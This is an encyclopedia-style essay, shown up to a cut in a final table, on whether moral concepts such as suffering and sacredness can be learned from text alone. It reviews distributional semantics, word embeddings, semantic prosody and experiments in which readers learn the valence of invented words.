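# Whether moral and evaluative concepts can be learned from text alone

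## The question and the terms it needs

Moral and evaluative concepts, such as suffering and sacredness, are concepts that people use to judge things as well as to describe them. Someone who says that an animal is suffering normally means that something bad is happening to it and that there is a reason to make it stop. Someone who calls a grove sacred normally means that nobody may cut it down for firewood. People acquire such concepts partly from experience, such as being in pain or standing in a temple while everyone around them goes quiet, and partly from what others say and write. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have asked how much of these concepts could be learned from language without the experience.

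Moral and evaluative concepts can certainly be learned from text alone to some extent. A person who had never felt pain could learn from books that suffering is bad, that people pity those who suffer, and that decent people try to relieve suffering. A person who grew up without any religion can read that one must not defile what is sacred. A text-only learner is a person or system that learns a concept only through language, without experiencing what the word names. Whether such a learner still lacks anything depends on what "knowing the concept" means, and the phrase covers at least three achievements.

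### Association, application and appreciation

Association is knowing what a word goes with and how people rate it. "Suffering" goes with illness, pity and relief, and people rate it as very unpleasant. "Sacred" goes with temples, relics and vows, and people rate it as good. Direct evidence about association includes counts of words in large bodies of text, experiments in which people read an invented word in pleasant or unpleasant sentences and then say how they feel about it, and attempts to predict people's ratings of words from text.

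Application is using a word correctly in new cases. Is a lobster suffering in boiling water? Is a marathon runner suffering in the last mile if she says she has never been happier? Is a war memorial sacred to people who believe in no god, and would a picnic on its steps profane it? A learner could know every companion word of "suffering" and "sacred" and still get these cases wrong, because those companions do not settle which features of a new case matter. Researchers can test application by giving a learner unfamiliar cases and comparing its verdicts with those of competent speakers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* recounts a hard version of this test, from the philosopher John McDowell, in which an outsider who does not grasp the sexual morality behind the word "chaste" has to predict what insiders will call chaste next. With a language model, it can be difficult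 to tell whether a case is unfamiliar, because the model has processed so much text.

Appreciation is grasping why what the word names matters. Someone who appreciates the badness of suffering sees the suffering itself as a reason to end it, and does not merely know that other people disapprove. Someone who appreciates the sacred can see why a believer would rather die than spit on a relic, while an observer without that appreciation could only predict that the believer would refuse. No rating or classification task measures appreciation directly, because a learner with perfect association and application could pass them all without it. The relevant evidence is indirect: studies of people who learned the words without the experience, experiments that alter a moral concept inside a language model to see whether its choices change, and philosophical arguments about what appreciation requires.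 Appreciation can also come before skilled application, as when a small child with earache understands why pain matters long before she can reason about whether lobsters feel it.

### How text carries information about meaning

The case for learning from text starts with an observation about where words occur, which the American linguist Zellig Harris gave its classic statement in *Distributional Structure* (1954). Harris defined an element's environment as the other elements that occur with it, each in its position, and its distribution as the sum of all its environments. He argued that differences in meaning correlate with differences in distribution. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same environments, except in sentences that contain both, such as a remark that one is a fancier name for the other. "Oculist" and "lawyer" share some environments but differ in many. For example,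 people often say that the same oculist has examined their eyes for twenty years, but they seldom say this of a lawyer. For Harris, the difference lies in how often each word occurs in such a sentence, whether or not the sentence is true.

In linguistics, the distributional hypothesis is that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes how researchers use it in reverse, inferring meaning from context. Distributional evidence is evidence about a word's meaning that comes from the words and contexts around it.

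Harris himself noted that people can have feelings that the available language does not readily express, and concluded that the structure of language need not match the structure of subjective experience. This is a serious reservation for a word like "suffering".

The field's slogan comes from Firth (1957), a British contemporary of Harris, who wrote in *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory, 1930-1955*, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." His example was "ass", which keeps company with "you silly" and "don't be such an". Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, read Harris and Firth closely and found that their theories diverge, although textbooks usually cite them together. Harris stayed within linguistic form. Firth treated the words that habitually occur together as only one level of meaning. He thought a full account also needed the "context of situation",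 which includes the people present, what they do without words, the objects around them and the effect of what they say. For "sacred", that would include the shoes left at the door and the lowered voices. A text-only learner has full access to the company words keep, but it gets only as much of the situations as somebody wrote down. Firth's line therefore supports learning from text alone less than its popularity suggests.

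### Embeddings and next-word prediction

A word embedding turns distributional evidence into numbers. It is a list of numbers standing for a word, computed so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. A toy version needs only two numbers per word. Suppose that in some small collection of texts "suffering" occurs 8 times near "pain" and once near "temple", "agony" occurs 4 times near "pain" and once near "temple", and "sacred" occurs once near "pain" and 6 times near "temple". The words then become the points (8, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 6), and one can draw an arrow to each from the origin. The usual measure of likeness is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

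$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2}{\sqrt{a_1^2+a_2^2}\;\sqrt{b_1^2+b_2^2}}$$

A cosine of 1 means the arrows point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. For "suffering" and "agony" the cosine is 33 / (8.06 × 4.12), or about 0.99. For "suffering" and "sacred" it is 14 / (8.06 × 6.08), or about 0.29. "Suffering" is nearly twice as frequent as "agony" in this example, but that makes almost no difference because the cosine depends only on the arrows' directions, not their lengths. Real embeddings have dozens to thousands of dimensions, and modern methods learn the numbers instead of counting neighbours, but the geometry is the same.

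Words with opposite values can have a high cosine. "Good" and "bad", for example, can lie close together because they fit many of the same gaps ("that was a ___ idea"). To recover value, researchers often subtract the list for "bad" from the list for "good", which gives a direction in the space, then measure how far along it other words lie.

Language models extend the same idea from words to whole passages. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a large language model learns to predict the next word, as CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* explains for general readers. Take the sentence "The guide asked us to remove our shoes because the ground was sacred." Given everything up to "was", the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.3 to "wet" and 0.1 to "sacred". The training program then computes an error, which is the negative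 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. Here that is −ln 0.1, about 2.3. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to give "sacred" a higher probability in this context, which reduces the error. Repeated over an enormous body of text, these adjustments give the model a good deal of information about which acts go with which places, and about much else. *Large Language Models*, a standard textbook chapter (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), attributes most of what such models learn about language and the world to next-word prediction.

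The model starts by assigning each token (a word or piece of a word) a fixed list of numbers called an embedding. Later layers revise those numbers according to the rest of the passage, so "sacred" ends up with different numbers in a sentence about a relic than in one about a politician's sacred cow.

### Measuring evaluation

Psychologists used people's judgments to place words in a space of this kind before computers could do it from text. *The Measurement of Meaning* (Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum, 1957) introduced the semantic differential, a form on which people rate a concept on seven-step scales between opposite adjectives. In the first large study, 100 psychology students rated 20 concepts, including SIN, GOD, MOTHER and FRAUD, on 50 scales such as rough–smooth. The researchers then ran a factor analysis, a procedure for finding a few underlying dimensions that explain why ratings on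 some scales rise and fall together.

The largest factor, evaluation (good–bad), accounted for 33.78% of the total variation in the ratings, compared with 7.62% for potency (strong–weak, heavy–light) and 6.24% for activity (fast–slow, active–passive). About half of the variation remained unexplained.

The choice of scales somewhat inflated evaluation's lead, as the team acknowledged. The scales came from the adjectives that students most often produced when they heard a noun, and nearly half of the 50 most common were evaluative. But later studies have found the same factor. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, took a recent survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words, and compared the ratings on 32 of the survey's scales with the numbers that represent the same words inside several language models. Evaluation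 was the leading dimension in both, while the next two dimensions matched less well. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports the same leading dimension in models' fixed embeddings, where the second dimension looked more like vibrancy (bland–savory, blank–colorful) than potency.

Later researchers mostly ask people to rate words on valence, arousal and dominance, which roughly correspond to evaluation, activity and potency. Valence is how good or bad, or how pleasant or unpleasant, people consider a word or what it refers to. Arousal is how exciting or calming they consider it, and dominance is how strongly they associate it with feeling in control. Published averages of these ratings are called affective norms.

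Osgood's table also shows how little information a valence score contains. The scale sacred–profane loaded 0.81 on evaluation (a loading is the correlation between a scale and a factor), and fragrant–foul loaded 0.84. Both loadings on potency were close to zero. A learner that knew only these coordinates would know that the sacred is good, but could barely distinguish it from the fragrant.

### Kinds of moral concept

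Philosophers call an evaluative concept thin if it describes little, like good or wrong, and thick if it both evaluates and describes, like cruel or courageous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives selfishness as an example of a thick concept. To call an act selfish is to criticise it and to say that the agent gave a certain priority to herself. Bernard Williams, who coined the term "thick concept", called such concepts both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". Philosophers still dispute whether the evaluation can be separated from the description.

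"Sacred" looks like a thick term, but "suffering" is harder to classify. The Stanford entry lists "painful" as plausibly a purely descriptive term. If "suffering" is also purely descriptive, then its badness is something people learn about suffering, not part of the word's meaning.

Psychologists more often sort moral concerns by topic. Moral Foundations Theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, distinguishes care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The word "suffering" falls mainly under care and "sacred" under sanctity, so success with one doesn't guarantee success with the other.

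### Information in text and possession of a concept

A ten-line program could score a word such as "suffering" by counting how often it occurs near words on a list of unpleasant ones. If its scores for thousands of words closely matched human ratings, that would show that text contains information about how unpleasant people find things. Hardly anyone would conclude that the program has the concept of suffering.

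People often confuse the question of whether text contains certain information with the question of whether a learner who extracts that information has the concept. To show that text contains a piece of information, it is enough to find one method that extracts it, however crude. Whether the learner has the concept depends partly on what happens inside the learner and partly on what having a concept requires. Philosophers dispute the latter, and some doubt that words cut off from the things they refer to have meaning at all. Harris drew a related distinction in 1954. He wrote that distributional structure does exist in the language, but that whether it also exists in the speakers is a separate question of fact, which analysing the language does not fully investigate.

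Failure is harder to interpret than success. When a system misjudges whether something is sacred, text may lack the relevant information, or the system may be too weak to use it. Earlier failures of small models are therefore poor evidence of a permanent limit.

The most capable language models are also imperfect examples of text-only learners. Many are trained on images as well as text, presumably including photographs of injured people and of people praying. After pre-training, developers usually train them further on human feedback. People score or compare the model's answers, and the training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. This feedback conveys approval and disapproval directly. If raters mark down callous replies about a dying patient, the model's gentler replies afterward may be due as much to the raters as to the text it was trained on. Word embeddings and text-only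 language models tested before the feedback stage give cleaner evidence about what can be learned from text alone.

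## What corpora show about the contexts of value-laden words

A corpus is a large collection of texts, such as newspaper articles, novels or forum posts. Linguists search corpora to see how people use a word when nobody is asking them about it. If people's evaluations affect how they write, words for good things and words for bad things should appear near different words. On average they do, but a learner who simply counted a word's good and bad neighbours could mistake some important good words for bad ones, or the reverse.

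### Semantic prosody

Even words that hardly seem evaluative can occur mostly in positive or negative contexts. The linguist John Sinclair observed in 1987 that the things that "set in" are mostly unpleasant, such as rot, decay and despair. Linguists call this pattern semantic prosody. A word has negative semantic prosody if its collocates, the words that frequently occur near it, are mostly negative, and positive semantic prosody if they are mostly positive. *How emotion is learned* (Snefjella, Lana and Kuperman, 2020) quotes the linguist Bill Louw's 1993 definition of semantic prosody as "a consistent aura of meaning with which a form is imbued by its collocates".

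The standard example is "cause". People rate the word by itself at an average of 5.13 on a scale from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant), which is almost exactly neutral. But the ten words that most often occur within four words after it in a large corpus of web pages are mostly negative: problems, death, damage, effect, harm, concern, pain, serious, cancer and action (Hauser and Schwarz 2023).

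The word "lack" has positive semantic prosody because the things people lack (skills, power, resources, knowledge) are mostly good, but saying that someone lacks skill is a criticism.

Hauser and Schwarz ran a series of experiments to test whether these colourings affect readers. In one, 405 people read that swallowing a substance either "causes" or "produces" endocrination of abdominal lipid tissue. Endocrination does not exist, so participants had to guess whether it was good or bad. Of those who read "causes", 72.9% thought it was bad, compared with 48.5% of those who read "produces".

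In another experiment, 601 people read that a politician's legislation had either "caused" or "produced" additional work for middle-class families. They estimated how much the families would like the legislation on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 3.0 for "caused" and 5.3 for "produced". The gap is probably so large because "additional work" is ambiguous, and sounds like jobs after "produced" but like paperwork after "caused". The difference was much smaller for a bank's slogan. People liked it slightly more with "lend", which has positive prosody, than with "loan", which has none (3.21 against 2.99 on a five-point scale).

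Semantic prosody also affects what people write. Participants who completed "The new supervisor caused..." used more negative words than those who completed "The new supervisor produced...".

Hauser and Schwarz also found the effect in a task with no message to interpret, which suggests that it doesn't come only from readers inferring that a writer chose "cause" because she thought the result was bad. Participants briefly saw one word and then sorted a second word, or a picture, as good or bad. People do this faster when both items have the same value, so seeing "love" speeds up the sorting of "happiness". Words with positive or negative prosody had the same kind of effect, even though other people had rated those words as similar in valence. People evidently have associations with these words that they don't report when asked.

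People more likely learn that "cause" is slightly bad from language than from experience of causes, since the sun causes warmth and vaccines cause immunity. However, speakers may also choose "cause" when they want to blame someone, in which case the badness is part of the word's meaning and explains the unpleasant words near it. Counting those words can't show whether they gave "cause" its negative meaning or resulted from it.

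Hauser and Schwarz tested only a few words, but they roughly estimated how many others might behave like them. Of 13,772 words, they found 307, or about 2%, whose neighbours' average rating was clearly pleasant or unpleasant and also clearly different from the word's own. (In both cases "clearly" meant by a tenth of the scale.) Neighbours may also be an unreliable guide to some of the other 98%, because the procedure picked out only words with clearly pleasant or unpleasant neighbours. It would have missed, for example, a very unpleasant word whose neighbours average out to neutral.

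### Context valence across the vocabulary

Snefjella and Kuperman (2016) measured how thousands of words relate to their contexts, using published word ratings and a large corpus of postings to Usenet newsgroups, an early kind of internet forum. For each occurrence of a word, they averaged the valence ratings of the five content words before it and the five after it, ignoring words such as "the" and "of". They then averaged these results over all the word's occurrences to get its context valence.

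Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "Volunteers brought food, comfort and compassion to suffering families after the flood." The content words around "suffering" are volunteers, brought, food, comfort, compassion, families and flood. Give them the invented ratings 6, 5, 7, 7.5, 7.5, 7 and 2.5. The average is 42.5 / 7, or about 6.1, which is on the pleasant side of neutral and therefore misleading about "suffering". The researchers hoped that such errors would largely cancel out over many thousands of sentences.

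Positive words tend to appear in positive contexts, and negative words in negative ones. *Emotional Words, Emotional Contexts*, by Dong, Mak and colleagues, reports that Snefjella and Kuperman found a correlation of 0.58 between a word's own valence and the valence of its contexts, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Snefjella and Kuperman's correlations were 0.48 for arousal and 0.72 for concreteness, which is how far a word refers to something people can perceive. In a corpus of children's stories, Dong, Mak and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 for valence.

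Dong and colleagues call the correlations medium to strong, while Snefjella and colleagues call the valence correlation weak. Squaring the correlation of 0.58 gives about 0.34, so context valence accounts for roughly a third of the variation in how people rate words, far more than chance would produce.

People rate "patriotic" and "rewarding" as much more positive than their contexts, and "blinded" and "motherless" as much more negative. Averaging probably explains part of the gap. An average over thousands of sets of ten neighbours will tend to fall near the middle of the scale, so almost any strongly positive or negative word will be more extreme than its surroundings. But some of the gap must come from what people use the words to talk about. For example, a story about a motherless child may well be about the people who took her in.

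The method is also limited as evidence about text-only learning because it relies on human ratings. To compute the context valence of "suffering", Snefjella and Kuperman needed ratings for "comfort", "flood" and the other neighbouring words, which earlier researchers had collected from people. A learner with only the newsgroup postings would lack these ratings, and so would not know which neighbouring words were pleasant.

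### Semantic orientation from a few seed words

More than a decade earlier, the computer scientists Peter Turney and Michael Littman had developed a method that needed very few human judgments. They started with a handful of seed words that were clearly positive, such as "good" and "excellent", or clearly negative, such as "bad" and "poor". They then measured whether a new word was more closely associated with the positive seeds or the negative ones, and called the result its semantic orientation.

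Their measure of association was pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would if they were scattered independently:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,s)=\log_2\frac{p(w,s)}{p(w)\,p(s)}$$

Here $p(w)$ and $p(s)$ are the probabilities of meeting each word, and $p(w,s)$ is the probability of meeting them close together. If the words are independent, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Semantic orientation is the association with the positive seeds minus the association with the negative ones. If we simplify by treating each group of seeds as a single word, $P$ or $N$, the formula becomes:

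$$\mathrm{SO}(w)=\mathrm{PMI}(w,P)-\mathrm{PMI}(w,N)=\log_2\frac{n(w,P)\;n(N)}{n(w,N)\;n(P)}$$

where $n(w,P)$ is the number of times the word occurs near a positive seed and $n(P)$ is the number of times positive seeds occur at all. The word's own frequency cancels out, so one can compare rare words with common ones.

Take some invented counts. The positive seeds and the negative seeds each occur 10,000 times in a corpus, and the word of interest occurs 30 times near a positive seed and 120 times near a negative one. Then

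$$\mathrm{SO}(w)=\log_2\frac{30\times 10{,}000}{120\times 10{,}000}=\log_2\frac{30}{120}=-2$$

A score of −2 means the word is four times as strongly associated with the negative seeds as with the positive ones. A score of +2 means the reverse, and 0 means the word is equally associated with both.

The seeds' frequencies matter when they differ. If the positive seeds occurred only 2,500 times in the same corpus, the same 30 co-occurrences with positive seeds and 120 with negative ones would give a score of log₂ 1, or 0, because the word would appear near positive seeds exactly as often as their rarity predicts. The imbalance usually goes the other way, because people tend to use more positive words than negative ones, so without the correction too many words would score as positive.

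The good-minus-bad direction in a word embedding applies much the same idea, using geometry instead of counts. Hauser and Schwarz describe a later dictionary that scored words by how often they appeared in tweets with happy or unhappy emoticons. In those tweets, "cause" appeared far more often with the unhappy ones, so a dictionary of this kind will mark it as negative even though people rate it as neutral. That makes the dictionary worse at predicting the rating but better at predicting how people will react to endocrination.

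Scoring words with seed words still requires some human judgment. The counts place each word between two poles, but Turney and Littman specified which pole was the good one. If a programmer swapped the two groups of seeds by mistake, every score would change sign, so −2 would become +2, and the program would still run normally.

### Words whose surroundings have the opposite value

A word that scored −2 on this measure might be "cruel", but it might also be "sacred" if the corpus consisted mostly of news reports about vandalism. People write that soldiers desecrated a sacred grove, or that a developer violated sacred ground, and a program that counts neighbouring words will lower the score of "sacred" because it appears near "desecrated" and "violated". In the same way, "suffering" occurs beside "relief" and "compassion" in charity appeals, and both words raise its score. How often this happens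 depends on the texts. "Sacred" would score higher in a corpus of hymns than in a corpus of court reports.

These errors come from counting all nearby words alike, which discards information in the text about how the words are related. "Desecrated" is a negative word, but only something that somebody holds sacred can be desecrated. "Relief" is a positive word, but people feel relief from things that are unwelcome. Like "lack", both words tend to have the opposite value to the thing they are about. A learner that took account of who did what to what could therefore interpret them correctly, and could treat "desecrated" as strong evidence that its object is precious.

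One simple way to keep some information about whether adjectives are positive or negative is to look only at pairs joined by "and". Speakers usually join adjectives of similar value this way, as in "a generous and friendly customer" or "dry and dusty soil". They are more likely to use "but" when combining praise with criticism.

### Telling kinds of evaluative word apart

A word's good and bad neighbours might show what kind of evaluative word it is, as well as whether it is positive or negative. Baumgartner (2022), in *Why are reckless socks not (more of) a thing?*, tested this with 45 adjectives that he and his colleagues had sorted into five classes in advance. The classes were thin (good, bad), thick and moral (compassionate, cruel), thick but not moral (delicious, disgusting), descriptive (yellow, dry), and what Baumgartner calls value-associated (homeless, sunny). Most people think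 it is bad to be homeless, for example, but calling someone homeless is not normally a criticism.

For each adjective, Baumgartner collected 500 Reddit comments in which "and" joined it to another adjective. He removed the sentences that his software could not analyse, which left 18,301. He took the sentiment of the other adjective from a dictionary that scores words from −1 (extremely negative) to 1 (extremely positive). He then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of belonging to one of two groups, to predict whether the original adjective was evaluative (thin or thick) or not (descriptive or value-associated). The model used the other adjective's sentiment and whether the sentence described something animate.

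He wanted to know what shape the relation has. Earlier work assumed that it was linear, so that every step away from neutral sentiment makes an evaluative word more likely by a constant amount. Baumgartner suspected a parabola, flat near neutral and steep towards the ends. Whether soil is dry and dusty or dry and rocky should hardly matter to whether "dry" is evaluative. The difference between "generous and friendly" and "impeccable and generous" might matter more. (The model he actually chose was more flexible than a parabola, with powers of sentiment up to the fifth.)

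The parabolic model classified 62.47% of the test sentences correctly and the linear model 61.24%. The difference was not significant, so the study gives no good reason to prefer the parabolic model. Both did only a little better than always choosing the more common answer, which would have been right 56.79% of the time. The parabolic model recognised 73.83% of the evaluative adjectives but only 47.53% of the non-evaluative ones, mistaking the rest for evaluative ones.

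Baumgartner then compared the classes in pairs, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Classes compared | Always guessing the commoner class | Linear | Parabolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive, thin | 60.76 | 67.69 | 67.85 |
| Descriptive, thick moral | 50.61 | 67.42 | 67.55 |
| Descriptive, thick non-moral | 53.10 | 64.23 | 65.46 |
| Value-associated, thin | 61.81 | 61.81 | 63.55 |
| Value-associated, thick moral | 50.99 | 60.17 | 59.43 |
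| Value-associated, thick non-moral | 50.09 | 55.15 | 58.17 |

Baumgartner's figures for value-associated and thin words contradict his claim that all of these models beat guessing by a significant margin. For these words, the linear model did exactly as well as guessing, and the parabolic model's margin of error includes the guessing rate. He also reports that the parabolic model was significantly better at separating value-associated from thick non-moral words, although the two margins of error overlap.

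Each prediction rests on one neighbouring adjective in a single sentence, so pooling the hundreds of sentences available for each word would presumably raise the low accuracies. A more serious limitation is that the study only compared evaluative classes with non-evaluative ones. It never compared thin words with thick ones, or moral thick words with non-moral ones, so the results don't show whether sentiment could distinguish "bad" from "cruel", or "cruel" from "disgusting". Sentiment alone seems unlikely to distinguish the second pair, because "cruel" differs from "disgusting", as used of a smell, mostly in what it describes.

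When a word often appears near negative words, this shows that people regard what it describes as bad, but not whether the word itself expresses that judgment. This is the problem with "homeless", and it also applies to "suffering", which belongs with "homeless" if it is purely descriptive and with "cruel" if it is not. Baumgartner's models did worst on a similar comparison.

Adjectives applied to people and animals were more likely to be evaluative than those applied to inanimate things. The effect was clear for adjectives that appeared with very positive words and disappeared for those that appeared with very negative ones. Baumgartner suggests that negative evaluations are socially risky, so speakers use them only when they mean them but use positive ones more freely. In survey experiments he cites, people found it less contradictory to call someone generous and deny meaning anything positive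 by it than to call someone selfish and deny meaning anything negative.

### From a pattern in text to a learner

The people who wrote "cause" next to "cancer" already knew that cancer is bad. Their evaluations produced a pattern in the text, but the pattern doesn't show that anyone learned an evaluation from it.

Snefjella and Kuperman compared their corpus figures with data on how people process words. People recognised words faster, learned them earlier and remembered them better if the words were positive and, independently, if their contexts were positive. Readers therefore seem to be sensitive to a word's contexts as well as to the thing it names. But these were familiar words, and the readers had encountered most of the things they named as well as the words that appear around them. To test whether reading alone can give a word its value, an experimenter has to use a word that the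 reader has never seen before.

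## Experiments on learning a new word's valence by reading

For these experiments, psychologists invent words such as "plurk" and "ceammy". Readers have never seen these words before, so if they come to like or dislike one during an experiment, the likely cause is what they have just read. Some invented words seem more pleasant than others even in isolation, presumably because of how they look and sound. When 60 people rated Snefjella and colleagues' invented words without any context, the averages ranged from 2.44 for "rotch" to 4.22 for "ceammy" on a scale from 1 (sad) to 9 (pleasant).

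### One trial, from passage to test

Suppose "plurk" means a digging tool. Three readers see the same sentence about using a plurk to dig a hole, but in different contexts. The first reads that some friends were planting flowers, the second that some people were working on the grounds, and the third that some murderers had to get rid of a body.

Each reader sees nine invented nouns, each in five different passages, with the 45 passages mixed together. Three of the nouns appear only in pleasant passages, three only in neutral ones and three only in unpleasant ones. The assignment rotates between readers, so that an ugly word like "rotch" does not always appear in unpleasant passages.

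After the passages, readers first say whether they have seen "plurk" before, and then "plirk", which sounds the same. They then rate how "plurk" makes them feel, on the same scale from 1 to 9. Next they try to define it, with up to two hints, and finally they match the invented words to a list of definitions. It matters that the rating comes before the hints, because the hints repeat the emotional part of the passages.

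Snefjella and colleagues deliberately chose nine emotionally neutral meanings, such as a boat, a musical instrument or a kitchen utensil. For example, spades aren't bad just because murderers have used them, so if readers rate a new word for "spade" lower after reading passages about murderers, the lower rating comes from the passages and not from the word's meaning.

### How much valence the words acquired

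The team ran five experiments with three sets of passages. Thirty-six students in a laboratory and 113 people online read the first set. Other people had rated the unpleasant passages at 2.47 on average, the neutral ones at 4.56 and the pleasant ones at 6.03. After reading, the online group rated the invented words in these passages at 5.04, 5.53 and 5.77 respectively, and the students gave similar ratings. The gap between unpleasant and pleasant was about 3.6 points for the passages, compared with 0.7 for the words online and 0.9 in the laboratory. The differences between the words were small but reliable, and the team reports that they lasted a week.

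After readers finished the unpleasant passages, they rated the new words at about 5, the middle of the scale. This was higher than other people had rated the same words before anyone had read the passages. Five unpleasant passages still made a word less pleasant than it would otherwise have been. But people rate "suffering" far more negatively, and nobody in these experiments read enough to show whether more passages would make a new word's rating that negative.

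The effect almost disappeared with the second set of passages. Neither 32 students nor 104 people online rated the words from pleasant passages reliably higher than those from unpleasant ones. The researchers had made these passages longer and easier to read, and they suggest that readers rely less on a passage's mood when they have better clues to a word's meaning. The unpleasant passages were also milder than in the first set, with a rating of 3.57.

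The third set, which 118 people read online, used a strict sentence template and a stronger emotional contrast, from 2.44 to 7.05. The effect reappeared, but the words differed by only about 0.4 points, roughly half the difference in the first set. If the strength of the emotion were the main factor, the third set should have produced the largest difference.

Snefjella and colleagues also report that readers learned words 10 to 20% more accurately in positive contexts. These figures compare the words that readers rated most positive with those they rated most negative, rather than words from pleasant and unpleasant passages. In the first online experiment, the gap was about 10% for recognising the spelling and 20% for each test of meaning. People may simply have given higher ratings to the words they felt they knew. The team could not rule this out, although they think their results don't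 require it. Their second set of passages gives some reason to take this explanation seriously, because the passages hardly affected the ratings, but readers still matched the words they rated higher to the right definitions more often.

### Adjectives from an alien's diary

Dong, Mak and colleagues (2024), in *Learning new words via reading*, tested adjectives instead of nouns. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Seventy-six adults read the diary of an alien who was learning English and sometimes lapsed into its own language. The diary contained 60 short narratives and 30 invented adjectives, each of which appeared twice in each of two narratives. In one narrative, the alien has a "plarous" argument with a friend, whose plarous words hurt its feelings. In another, it has a "picial" time with its family and enjoys the picial scenery.

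Learning "plarous" is a different task from learning "plurk". "Plurk" means a spade no matter who uses it, but "plarous" describes the argument itself, and a sensible reader will guess that it means something like "nasty". The first kind of experiment tests whether a word with a neutral meaning takes on the feeling of its context. The diary mostly tests whether readers can work out that a word is evaluative, and whether it is positive or negative. That is closer to how someone would learn "cruel" or "sacred" from books.

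With the diary out of sight, the adults typed one English word that they thought meant the same as "plarous", and the researchers looked up that word's published valence rating instead of asking how "plarous" made them feel. The ratings averaged 4.89 for adjectives from negative narratives, 5.62 for neutral ones and 5.98 for positive ones.

In another test, the adults completed new sentences by choosing among three of the invented adjectives, one from each kind of narrative. They were right 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Because the sentences were new, this is some evidence that the adults could apply the words. But the correct answer was always the adjective with the matching valence, so a reader who remembered only that "plarous" was something bad could do well. The researchers acknowledge that the test cannot separate learning a word's meaning from learning its valence.

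A day later, the adults judged each adjective as positive, neutral or negative. They got 42% right overall but only 37% of the negative ones, even though they recognised the spelling of those best. They seem to have scored low because they were reluctant to answer "negative", which they did only 28% of the time. Someone guessing with the same reluctance would get about 28% of the negative adjectives right, not the 33% expected from choosing evenly among the three answers. Allowing for how often they gave each answer, the adults beat guessing by 9 points on the negative adjectives, 10 on the positive and 7 on the neutral, so they had learned all three kinds about equally well.

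### Children's reading and children's writing

The same team gave a shorter diary, with 15 adjectives in 30 narratives, to 120 children aged 7 to 11 in British primary schools and analysed the results for 118 of them. Dong and colleagues report that the English words the children offered as meanings had an average valence of 3.27 for the negative narratives, 5.90 for the neutral and 7.31 for the positive. The gap between the negative and positive averages is nearly four times as large as it was for adults.

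The children, however, had the narrative in front of them when they answered, so a child who read that somebody's "lenful" words hurt the alien's feelings could suggest "mean" without remembering anything about "lenful". When the children had to judge the adjectives from memory, they were right 37% of the time, against 33% for guessing. This was statistically better than chance, and older children did better than younger ones, but the gain was less than one extra correct answer in 15. Children of this age can evidently infer a word's valence well from a passage, but they remember little of it after two passages.

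The researchers also checked whether ordinary writing contains the cue they had built into the diary. They analysed 103,541 stories that children aged 7 to 13 entered in a BBC competition, using the same ten-word windows as Snefjella and Kuperman. Across 24,383 words, the correlation between a word's valence and that of its contexts was 0.46, and it changed little with the writers' age. However, the analysis covered what children write rather than what they read, and the valence ratings came from adults.

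The valence of a word's context is a much weaker cue in the stories than in the experiments. The words' ratings ranged from 1.40 to 8.53, but the average valence of their contexts ranged only from 4.83 to 6.54. Readers in an experiment meet a new word only in cheerful passages or only in grim ones, whereas a child reading at home meets it in a mixture, and the words around almost any word are, on average, mildly pleasant. To learn that a word is strongly negative, the child probably needs to meet it many more times, or to notice how the sentences describe the thing rather than just absorb their general mood.

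### Abstract words and repeated passages

Several psychological theories predict that emotion matters more for learning abstract words, such as "sacred" and "suffering", than concrete ones, because the learner has nothing to see or handle. Lana (2021) tested this prediction on 154 adult readers in *Learning abstract words*, a thesis that became an article with Victor Kuperman. Four of her invented nouns had concrete meanings, such as a boat or a plant, and five had abstract ones: temptation, psyche, religion, economics and chance. She did not tell the readers that they would be tested.

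The result was the opposite of the prediction. Readers rated the concrete words at an average of 5.09 after unpleasant passages and 5.83 after pleasant ones. The abstract words averaged 5.30 and 5.52, which was not a significant difference, although other people had found the two kinds of passage about equally emotional.

This seems to be evidence against learning the value of "sacred" from text, but I would give it little weight because of the passages' subject matter.

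In one passage, a man overcomes a strong temptation to photograph a building that is full of light, people or blood. The blood makes the scene horrible, but it doesn't indicate whether temptation is good or bad. By contrast, when people write about suffering, they usually say or imply something about the suffering itself. The diary adjectives were also fairly abstract, but they did acquire valence, perhaps because the emotional sentences described the same things the alien applied them to.

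Lana's readers also learned the abstract words less well, matching about 35% of them to the right definition, compared with 54% of the concrete ones. Readers who are unsure what a word means may struggle to associate a feeling with it. Lana does not claim to have refuted the theories, since they draw mostly on evidence from children, who learn over years, while her readers were adults in a single short session.

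Another experiment, with 196 Chinese speakers, compared readers who saw an invented word repeatedly in the same passage with readers who saw it in different passages. The passages affected the word's valence only when they were repeated. People outside laboratories rarely read the same passage several times in a row, so this result casts doubt on whether ordinary reading has the same effect. But Snefjella and colleagues and Lana found transfer with varied passages, so repetition is not always necessary. Repetition may also help readers remember a particular scene, and their ratings could then reflect the scene more than the word. In the varied condition, higher-rated words still went with better vocabulary scores, which again suggests that people may like the words they know.

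The table gives the difference in average valence between words from positive and negative passages, on scales from 1 to 9.

| Experiment | Invented words | Passages per word | What received the valence score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snefjella and colleagues, first set | 9 concrete nouns | 5 | The invented word | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Snefjella and colleagues, second set | 9 concrete nouns | 5 | The invented word | Not reliable |
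| Snefjella and colleagues, third set | 9 concrete nouns | 5 | The invented word | 0.4 |
| Lana, concrete | 4 nouns | 5 | The invented word | 0.7 |
| Lana, abstract | 5 nouns | 5 | The invented word | 0.2, not significant |
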